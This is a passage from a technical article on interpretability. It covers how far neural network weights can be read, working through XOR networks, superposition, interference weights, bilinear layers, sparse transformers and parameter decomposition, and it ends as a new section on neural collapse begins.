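Other symmetries are harder to remove. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four more ways that different weights can produce the same function. Not every network has these symmetries, and the paper cites a proof that, under certain conditions, a network's function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

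Even with that guarantee, a network's answers on a dataset wouldn't identify the network, because a dataset contains only some of the possible inputs. A and B agree on the four input combinations in XOR, but at (0.5, 0.5) A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Tests on XOR alone could not distinguish them, even though A counts the inputs and B compares them.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a single trained network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR, then searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then looked for ways to describe each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' values, and found about 536 descriptions per circuit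 on average.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of circuit descriptions per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because fewer units were available for each gate. Large networks that perform many tasks might therefore be less ambiguous than these results suggest. In every case the weights are known exactly, but people can draw different conclusions from them about the method the network uses.

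### Exact readings within a region

Path products become exact if we include only the units that are active. As long as no unit switches on or off, each ReLU either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. Network A has three such regions:

| inputs | active units | output |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ below 0 | none | 0 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ between 0 and 1 | the counting unit | *x*₁ + *x*₂ |
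| *x*₁ + *x*₂ above 1 | both | 2 − *x*₁ − *x*₂ |

The path products of −1 are the correct weights for the last region only. Network B outputs *x*₁ − *x*₂ when *x*₁ is larger and *x*₂ − *x*₁ when *x*₂ is larger. Its path products of 0 would be correct in a region where both units are active, but no such region exists. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a similar complication in another XOR network, which divides the plane into three regions but has a fourth formula for a combination of active and inactive units that occurs in none of them.

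*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that any ReLU network is equivalent to a finite set of linear models, each of which applies only within its own convex region. *SpecXAI* (2023) explains that differentiating the output with respect to each feature gives the local weights for an input, and therefore describes such networks as effectively interpretable for a specific input.

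At the input (0.9, 0.8), for example, both units of A are active, the output is 0.3, and each input has a local weight of −1. The unit nearest to switching off receives 0.7, and its incoming weights have a length of √2. By the distance formula for linear classifiers, the local weights therefore stay the same for any change to the input shorter than 0.7/√2, or about 0.49. A larger change may switch the unit off and reverse the sign of both local weights.

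Local contributions can be misleading even where the local weights are exact. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes a method called Gradient×Input, which multiplies each local weight by its feature's value. At (0.9, 0.8), the contributions are −0.9 and −0.8, which suggests that both inputs lower the output. But the output there is 0.3, higher than the 0 it would be if both inputs were zero. The contributions leave out the local bias of 2. In a linear classifier the bias is the same for every input, but here it is 2 only because the inputs are large enough to activate both units. Koenen and Wright point out that the linear approximation behind the method is good only close to the input.

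Local weights also describe the network rather than the rule it was trained on. At (0.9, 0.2), A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 both classify the point as "yes". But the local weight of *x*₁ is −1 in A and 1 in B.

A network with more units can have a huge number of regions. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST* trains a network with one hidden layer of 40 ReLU units, which classifies 95.3 percent of the test digits correctly, more than a typical linear classifier does. If no unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of the others', each of the 2^40 combinations of active and inactive units has its own region. That is about 1.1 trillion regions for only 60,000 MNIST training images, so the network could have a different set of templates for almost every image, whereas a linear classifier has one set for all of them.

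The page also shows some of the hidden units' incoming weights as 28 by 28 pictures. These can reveal problems with training. For instance, if a picture looks unstructured, the network may not be using that unit. But each picture belongs to a hidden unit instead of a digit. To read it, we would also need to know the unit's ten outgoing weights, when the unit is active, and which other units are active with it.

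### More features than units

Reading hidden weights also requires knowing what the hidden units respond to. This is obvious in A and B, but in large networks many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a large weight from it to a later unit could relate to either. *Zoom In* (2020), which proposed studying networks as circuits of features connected by weights, notes that combinations of units are sometimes more useful to study than single units, especially when the units are polysemantic.

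One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Here "feature" means any property the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text, not only an input number. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows superposition in networks that had to compress a list of numbers into a shorter list and then recover the original.

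The simplest case compresses two features into one number, *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and recovers them as relu(*h*) and relu(−*h*), which are the two hidden units of network B. If only *x*₁ is on, *h* is 1 and the recovered values are correctly 1 and 0. If only *x*₂ is on, *h* is −1 and they are correctly 0 and 1. If both are on, *h* is 0 and both recovered values are 0 when they should be 1. Storing features this way is worthwhile only if they are rarely on together.

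Elhage and colleagues found this pattern when they compressed 20 features into five dimensions. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With a ReLU, it did the same if the features were usually active. But when most features were zero most of the time, it stored more than five, and the stored features interfered with one another. This is possible because the ReLU can remove small amounts of interference.

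### Interference weights

Superposition affects the weights between features as well as the features themselves. In the example with two features, multiplying the compressing weights by the recovering weights gives *x*₂ a direct weight of −1 on the recovered value of *x*₁. The task was only to copy each feature, so *x*₂ should have no effect on that value, but it does because both features share one number.

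Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss two definitions of interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. An interference weight can be the difference between a network's actual weight and the one it would have without compression, or a weight whose removal doesn't increase the loss. In their simplest experiment, they compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the network twice from different random starts. The useful weights were positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

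Retraining may therefore be a way to tell interference weights from useful ones. The size of a weight isn't enough, because in a more complicated task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, some interference weights were as large as useful ones. Olah and colleagues, who present their results as preliminary, think interference may be the main obstacle to describing how a whole network works instead of how it handles one input.

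In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson then looked for interference in an actual language model. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, with only one layer and 2.9 million parameters. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its 4,096 tokens and 1,024 text positions are easy to interpret, but its hidden units are not, so the researchers trained a wider substitute for the hidden layer, with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret.

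They then multiplied the model's matrices together to get a direct weight between each pair of readable parts that can affect each other. This produced about 331 million weights, of which about 21 million link tokens and positions to possible next tokens. But the model can't set the direct weights independently, because everything passes through a list of only 256 numbers.

One of their examples is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. When the text so far ends in "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If the direct weights had been trained separately, cross-entropy would have pushed this one down, because any probability given to "utions" after "IN" would have been an error.

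The model still gets the word right because it adds the scores from several paths, and "E" scores fairly high on all of them, although it comes first on none. The highest-scoring token is "Mrs" on the path from the current token and its position, "ely" on the path through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and "ATION" on the path through the hidden layer. The weight to "utions" does raise that token's logit by the stated amount, as it would in a linear classifier, but its size does not show that the model has learned anything about which tokens follow "IN".

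Turner and colleagues measured each weight's effectiveness, which is roughly how much the predicted probabilities would change without it. They also tested a sample of weights by removing each one, counting it as helpful if the loss rose and harmful if the loss fell. Both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights pointed to Arabic-script tokens and were ineffective or harmful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters, which makes sense.

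Another path through the network may cancel the effect of a weight that looks important. One feature is active almost only at line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect it through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. The small weight from the line-break token matters less than the strongly negative weights from spaces and other whitespace, which stop those tokens from activating the feature in the same contexts.

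Most of the 331 million weights do very little. Removing the least effective 70 percent increased the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent increased it by about 0.07. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats, and giving every token the same probability would give a loss of 8.32. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones increased the loss far more.

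But removing 85 percent still leaves about 50 million weights, far too many to read and many more than the original model had. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, and keeping only 1 percent of the total, close to the original number of parameters, harmed the model considerably. Turner and colleagues suspect that the tokens and features they used are the wrong parts to connect. The model might become much easier to read if a few weights between grammatical categories could replace thousands between individual tokens, but nobody has found such a description.

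### Opacity without XOR

A hidden layer can be hard to read even when the classes are linearly separable. For example, the hidden unit relu(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) computes AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are on. Turning on *x*₁ has no effect unless *x*₂ is on, even though the product of the weights along the path from *x*₁ to the output is 1. A linear classifier with the score *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.5 gives the same answers, but turning on either input always adds 1 to its score.

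In a larger example, Méloux and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers to distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, which a flat boundary can separate without error on the MNIST training images. They searched only the last few layers, which have three units each before the single output, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the network's answers. A linear classifier could do the same job with 784 weights and a bias. The number of circuits doesn't directly measure how hard the weights are to read. It is probably so high because the network is much larger than the task requires, and it can't be due to inseparable classes.

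In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with only three on at a time. Each of the 4,950 outputs is linearly separable on its own. The network had 1,000 hidden ReLU units, and every unit contributed to every output. Within a unit, each input had one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in no visible pattern. Even in networks with enough hidden units to give each pair its own, training didn't produce that simpler arrangement.

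Newgas was nevertheless able to explain how the network works. For any two inputs, the hidden units fall into four groups, depending on which of the two weights each input has. Suppose we ignore the other inputs and give each unit a bias of 0.05:

| inputs | both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both off | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| only the first on | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
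| only the second on | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| both on | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is AND. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over many units in each group reduces it. Nobody could find this explanation by looking at one weight at a time, because a weight of 0.1 affects thousands of outputs.

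This experiment tests more than separability, because Newgas trained the network to output exactly 0 or 1 using squared error. No linear layer can do that for AND, even though it can get every yes-or-no answer right with a threshold. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained avoid this problem because they only had to copy their inputs, which is a linear task. Superposition still appeared, because there were fewer dimensions than features.

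Some nonlinear models are easy to read. A decision tree can compute XOR by checking whether *x*₁ is on and then whether *x*₂ is on. A linear classifier can also compute XOR if the product *x*₁*x*₂ is added as an input, and bilinear layers, which multiply weighted sums together, can represent such products without a ReLU. Even network A is readable, because three short formulas cover every possible input, whereas the MNIST network with 40 hidden units could need more than a trillion formulas.

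## Models that handle interactions and can still be read from their weights

A linear classifier can compute XOR if it is given the product *x*₁*x*₂ as an extra feature, but someone has to choose that product in advance. Some models learn interactions from data and can still be read from their weights, either because they contain few interactions or because a calculation on the weights reveals them.

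### Curves and pair tables

An additive model replaces each weight with a learned curve. Its score is

*b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where *f*₁(*x*₁) is the height of the first feature's curve at that feature's value. These heights are the features' contributions, so anyone can list them for a prediction just as for a linear classifier. A plot of each curve shows everything the model does with that feature.

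A curve for a feature can separate some classes that a single weight can't. In an earlier example, a feature was always 1 in the positive class and either 0 or 4 in the negative class, and its weight after training was zero. A curve that peaks at 1 separates these classes perfectly.

But no choice of curves computes XOR. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) always add up to the same total as the scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because both totals contain the bias twice and each curve's height at 0 and at 1 once. XOR requires one total to be negative and the other positive.

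The remedy is to add a term *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) that depends on both features together. For two switches, this term is a table of four numbers:

| | switch 2 off | switch 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| switch 1 off | −1 | 1 |
| switch 1 on | 1 | −1 |

For features with many values, the table becomes a heatmap, with one feature along each side and colour for the size of the contribution.

With a pair term, different curves can give the same scores. For example, we could raise the curve of switch 1 by 5 at "on" and subtract 5 from both numbers in the bottom row of the table without changing any score. A common convention moves whatever a single feature can explain into its curve, which makes every row and column of the table average zero. The table above already meets this condition if all four combinations are equally common, so both curves are flat. A flat curve therefore means only that the feature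 has no effect on average, and a reader also has to check every pair table that includes that feature.

Pair terms could also have helped the apartment model, which overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. A pair term for bedrooms and bathrooms could lower the predicted price only for apartments with unusually many bathrooms for their number of bedrooms. A curve for bathrooms alone could make the third bathroom add less than the second, but it would do so in large apartments too.

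With 20 features there are 190 pairs, and few people would study 190 heatmaps. One way to choose is to fit the curves first, then keep only the few pairs that would most reduce the remaining errors. This finds XOR, because it tests both features together, but it can't find the parity of three inputs, since any two of them are uninformative without the third. Images contain so many pairs of pixels that a small selection is unlikely to describe a digit.

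### Multiplying two weighted sums

A bilinear layer can represent all these pairs with far fewer weights. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them, without an activation function. For two inputs, the result is

(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)(*v*₁*x*₁ + *v*₂*x*₂) = *w*₁*v*₁*x*₁² + (*w*₁*v*₂ + *w*₂*v*₁)*x*₁*x*₂ + *w*₂*v*₂*x*₂².

The weights therefore fix how strongly each pair of inputs interacts, whatever values the inputs take. A ReLU layer, by contrast, has no simple formula for its interactions that holds for all inputs, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear Decomposition*.

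With more inputs, it is convenient to put the coefficients in a square table *Q*, called the interaction matrix, with one row and one column per input. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ appears twice in this table, once in row *i* and once in row *j*, so each entry gets half of its coefficient:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (*w*ᵢ*v*ⱼ + *w*ⱼ*v*ᵢ) / 2.

The unit's output is the sum of *q*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ over all rows and columns. A dense layer after the bilinear layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the units' outputs, so adding up the units' matrices with the same weights gives one interaction matrix per class. If the weighted sums multiplied within each unit also have biases, we can treat each bias as the weight of an input that always equals 1. Multiplying the other inputs by this constant gives the model ordinary linear terms.

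For MNIST, each digit's matrix has 307,720 distinct entries, one for each pair of pixels and one for each pixel's square. A classifier with a separate weight for each entry would need about three million weights for the ten digits. A bilinear layer with 100 hidden units and the dense layer after it together need only 157,800.

The matrix is also less arbitrary than the hidden weights. Doubling *w* and halving *v* changes a unit's weights but not its matrix. Reordering the units doesn't change the layer's matrix either. Any two layers that give the same output for every input have the same interaction matrix.

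### Eigenvectors as squared templates

Nobody can read 307,720 numbers, so the next step is to break the matrix into simpler pieces. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. A symmetric matrix such as *Q* always has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are these eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, and *λ*₁, *λ*₂ and so on are their eigenvalues, the output becomes

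*λ*₁(*u*₁·*x*)² + *λ*₂(*u*₂·*x*)² + …

Each term compares the input with one template, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. No term mixes two templates.

XOR is small enough to work through, and it is simplest with inputs of +1 and −1. The product *x*₁*x*₂ needs a single hidden unit with *w* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1). Its interaction matrix is

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | ½ |
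| *x*₂ | ½ | 0 |

Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of ½. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), so (1, −1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of −½. To have length 1, both vectors have to be divided by √2, and the output is then

*x*₁*x*₂ = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)²/4 − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²/4.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | term for (1, 1) | term for (1, −1) | output |
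|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The template (1, 1) detects that the inputs agree, and (1, −1) detects that they differ. XOR is true when they differ, so the logit for "yes" is this output with its sign reversed.

Squaring makes a template more flexible than a row of a linear classifier. An image that matches the template's positive regions scores the same as one that matches its negative regions equally well. An image that matches both scores low, because the two matches cancel before squaring. For the horses in CIFAR-10, a squared template with positive weights for a head on the left and negative weights for a head on the right would give a higher score to horses facing either way than to the two-headed horse that fits the linear template.

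### Reading a bilinear MNIST classifier

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers with one bilinear layer and calculated the eigenvectors for each class from the weights alone. On MNIST, the models classified 97.2 to 98.1 percent of test images correctly, compared with about 90 percent for a linear softmax classifier.

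The eigenvector with the largest positive eigenvalue usually looks like a typical example of its digit or one of the digit's strokes. For the digit 5, the top two eigenvectors respond to the upper horizontal stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lower the score and are harder to interpret. One of those for the 5 seems to respond to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 has a horizontal stroke. On a similar dataset of clothing, the top eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

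These pictures depend on how the model was trained. Without measures to prevent overfitting, the eigenvectors put a lot of weight on stray pixels near the edge of the image. When Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images, the eigenvectors looked more like digits. A moderate amount of noise also raised test accuracy from 97.6 to 98.1 percent, but the largest amount lowered it to 97.2 percent.

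Only a few of each digit's 512 eigenvalues were far from zero. Keeping just a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01 percent, so there are perhaps a few dozen templates to look at, compared with ten for a linear classifier. The same templates apply to every image, whereas the MNIST network with 40 ReLU units was less accurate and could need different templates for almost every image.

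Retraining gives similar but not identical results. The top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, depending on the size of the model, which means they were about 26 to 37 degrees apart. Eigenvectors this similar show the same stroke, but they differ too much for the value of a single pixel to tell us much. A linear classifier trained to the minimum of its loss on overlapping classes is more reproducible, because the differences between its rows are the same in every run.

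Pearce and colleagues also tested whether they could read a rule from the weights when someone else had chosen it. In a 2023 challenge, Stephen Casper had trained a network to label an MNIST image "true" if it was similar either to one particular image of a 1 or to that image with black and white swapped. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset, a hint and several methods to work this out. The original network wasn't bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply their method to it. They trained a bilinear network on the same task instead. The matrix for "true" minus "false" had one large eigenvalue, 0.19, whose eigenvector looked like that image of a 1. The other eigenvalues were at most about 0.04 in size.

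The task suits the method unusually well. The target and its negative match the template with opposite signs, and squaring removes the sign, so a single term expresses the whole rule. The researchers also already knew the target, but someone who had never seen the training data could have found it in this picture.

A more practical test is to use the eigenvectors to predict the model's mistakes. Without running the model, Pearce and colleagues used them to construct patterns that, when added to images of other digits, make the model mistake them for a 3. The patterns lowered accuracy much more than versions with the same pixels shuffled. For a model trained without noise, they could build a pattern that changes only pixels near the edge, where fewer than 1 percent of the images have any ink.

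### Bilinear layers in language models

Bilinear layers do not seem to make language models much worse. In experiments that Pearce and colleagues cite, they worked better than ReLU layers and almost as well as SwiGLU, a layer common in leading models. In Pearce and colleagues' own comparison, bilinear layers reached the same loss in the same training time, but a slightly higher loss on the same amount of data.

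A bilinear layer's weights are harder to read in a language model, because a middle layer's inputs and outputs don't have obvious meanings, as pixels and digits do. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a layer's inputs or outputs as a combination of a few features from a large list. They then used the bilinear layer's weights to calculate how each pair of input features affects an output feature.

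In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature raises the probability of words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. Its largest interactions are between features for words such as "not" and features that favour negative words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect by itself. The matrix of these interactions has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. The matrix for a single product, such as *x*₁*x*₂, has two opposite eigenvalues, ½ and −½, so the layer seems to multiply "there is a negation" by "the next word is likely to be negative".

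Pearce and colleagues picked this example because it was clear. They also checked many output features in three language models with up to 16 layers. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's actual value, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variance unexplained, so two eigenvectors describe a feature only roughly.

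The reading also depends on the quality of the features from the autoencoders, which researchers train on data. The eigenvectors may mix several concepts, partly because they must be at right angles to one another and meaningful patterns often aren't.

Stacking bilinear layers also makes them harder to read. Consecutive linear layers merge into one, but two bilinear layers multiply products by products, so the output depends on products of four inputs. An MNIST image has about 16 billion groups of four different pixels. The weights still determine the coefficient of every group exactly, but nobody has a way to read them all, so researchers study one layer at a time.

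### Networks with very few weights

Another approach keeps the activation functions and removes most of the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A hidden unit with three inputs can combine them in at most 2³, or 8, ways, far fewer than a unit with hundreds of inputs.

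To test whether this helps, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that still did the task well when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary model with the same loss. Freezing only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

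One task is to end a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needs only nine weights between its parts and works as follows:

1. In an early layer, one hidden unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the unit for any quotation mark to find where the text began.
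3. The head copies the value of the other unit from there, and its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

The active parts of this circuit have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

Another circuit determines whether a list of numbers in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and uses a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. From this circuit, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model write one closing bracket too few. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model write one closing bracket too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before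 the list. Reading a linear classifier's weights allows the same kind of prediction about inputs nobody has tried.

This circuit was much harder to isolate. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and smaller parts left out of the short description have another 1,217. Each circuit took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied because these looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts are still spread over several units that also have other functions.

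The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them to match the best ordinary models.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal values at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar test with the colon that ends some lines of code had a weaker effect.

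A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, not just as parts of circuits for chosen tasks. This share is far larger than in ordinary models. The comparison includes one of Gao and colleagues' models and Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Weights at zero need no explanation, so most of a sparse model's weight table can be read one weight at a time, but a weight may still have different effects in different circuits.

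### Splitting trained weights into parts

Bilinear and sparse models have to be trained specially so that their weights can be read. Parameter decomposition is instead an attempt to write the weights of an ordinary trained network as a sum of simpler sets of weights, called components, only a few of which matter for any given input.

The toy network that compresses two features into *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ shows the idea. Its compressing weights are (1, −1), and so are its recovering weights. We can split them into two components:

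| | compressing weights | recovering weights |
|---|---|---|
| component for *x*₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| component for *x*₂ | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| sum | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

If only *x*₁ is on, removing the component for *x*₂ doesn't change the network's output, and vice versa. Within each component, the weights multiply to 1, so the feature is copied correctly. The misleading weight of −1 from *x*₂ to the recovered *x*₁ comes from multiplying a compressing weight in one component by a recovering weight in the other, so it disappears when we read each component separately.

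*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such components by training. The training penalises the components if they don't add up to the original weights, if many of them are needed to reproduce the network's output on an input, and if they are complicated, which roughly means spanning many directions or layers. The method found the correct components, up to small errors, in three toy networks where these were already known. One was a larger version of the network above, another computed more functions than it had hidden units, and the third spread each function over several layers.

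This method is impractical for large models because each component is as big as the whole network. For a network with 67 million parameters, a hundred components would contain 6.7 billion numbers. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced a more efficient version. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that this version builds components from rank-one pieces of weight matrices and trains a separate function to estimate which pieces matter for an input. A rank-one piece computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by that sum, and adds the result to the output.

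In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a further version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Like the 2025 version, it is designed to keep the output the same whichever combination of supposedly unimportant pieces is removed. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once, because two pieces can cancel each other. Removing both then changes nothing, although removing either one alone would. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the 2025 version tested random ones, and the new version also searches for the most damaging ones.

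The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 are needed for each token. Some pieces in the attention layers have clear functions even though they span several attention heads. For example, one piece responds to certain forms of "to be", and together with another it detects the word "it" followed by such a verb. Such a pair multiplies a weighted sum for the current token by a weighted sum for an earlier token, then adds a multiple of the product to the attention score. This is the same kind of interaction as in a bilinear layer, and the whole score is the sum of many such products. As a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

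These pieces reproduce the model only approximately. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats, and all the pieces together gave 2.72. Keeping only the pieces that matter for each token raised the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model reached that loss after about 8 to 12 percent of its training, so the pieces that people would read leave out much of what it learned later.

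Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how far the model's predictions moved when an adversary chose which unimportant pieces to remove. The difference was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search and 25 nats after 160. A model that gave every token the same probability would differ from the original by at most 10.8 nats, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces are clearly essential. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every attack, but it is unclear how much failure is acceptable.

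### Doubts about complete descriptions

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to describe whole models in this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into readable components. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could help with safety within about 18 months.

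Difficulty is one reason for the change, but Lindsey also writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people now need other ways to notice misbehaviour. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text can help with that even if they don't explain any of its weights. The change is therefore evidence that full descriptions are a long way off, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

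In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata (2026) disputes the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units because they run out of room. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a large language model, about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of hidden units, counted separately) had one main function, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata also retrained the image classifier InceptionV1 with newer design features. In the original, almost no units in the last layer were easy to interpret, but in the new version at least 99 percent were. If this is right, researchers could study a network's own units without first splitting its weights into new parts.

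Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. An earlier project had found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's units interpretable, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the two figures don't measure the same thing. Even a correct label for every unit would leave much of a network unexplained. Newgas trained an AND network in which the job of every input and output was known from the start, but could make sense of the weights only by considering hundreds of hidden units together.

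## Linear classifiers on top of learned features

The last layer of an ordinary deep classifier is usually a dense layer that feeds straight into softmax. This makes it a linear classifier like those at the start of this article, except that its inputs are the outputs of the last hidden layer instead of pixels or word counts. Engineers call these inputs learned features because training determines them along with the weights.

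### How hidden layers separate the classes

The last layer can classify every training example correctly only if the hidden layers have made the classes linearly separable. Network A, which computes XOR, shows how this can happen. Its two hidden units first compute *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, then apply a ReLU to get the learned features *h*₁ and *h*₂:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | answer | before the ReLU | after the ReLU | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ − 0.5 |
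|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | no | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | −0.5 |

Before the ReLU, the "yes" point lies halfway between the two "no" points, so no line can separate the classes. The ReLU changes a single number, from −1 to 0, which moves one "no" point so that the three points no longer lie on a line. The boundary *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ = 0.5 then separates the classes. Network B instead separates them by sending both "no" inputs to the same point.

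Nobody has to tell the hidden layers to do this. As Alain and Bengio (2016) explain in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, cross-entropy puts pressure directly on the last layer's inputs to become linearly separable. The derivative of the loss with respect to these inputs is

Σ (*p*_*k* − *y*_*k*) × row *k*,

so the loss falls if an example's features move towards the row of the correct class and away from the rows of the others. Training can't move the features directly, but it can change the hidden weights that produce them.

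Actor and colleagues moved the features directly. They trained a linear classifier on pictures of clothing, froze it, and used this derivative to update the pictures. Accuracy rose from 84.2 to 97.9 percent after one update and to 99.99 percent after five. The updates require the correct labels, so this method cannot classify new pictures.

### Reading the last layer

Everything that holds for a linear classifier's weights also holds for the last layer's weights. In network A, each one-unit increase in *h*₂ lowers the score by exactly 2. We can call *h*₂ "both inputs are on" because the network is small enough for us to work out what *h*₂ computes. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, uses 2,048 learned features to score the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, so its last layer has about two million weights. Each weight gives the exact effect of one feature on one class's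 score, but nobody has defined what the features represent.

The distance formula gives the shortest step in the learned features that changes the answer, but there may be no image that produces that step. A tiny change to the pixels may also move the features a long way, so a large distance from the boundary doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same when the image changes slightly.

### Neural collapse

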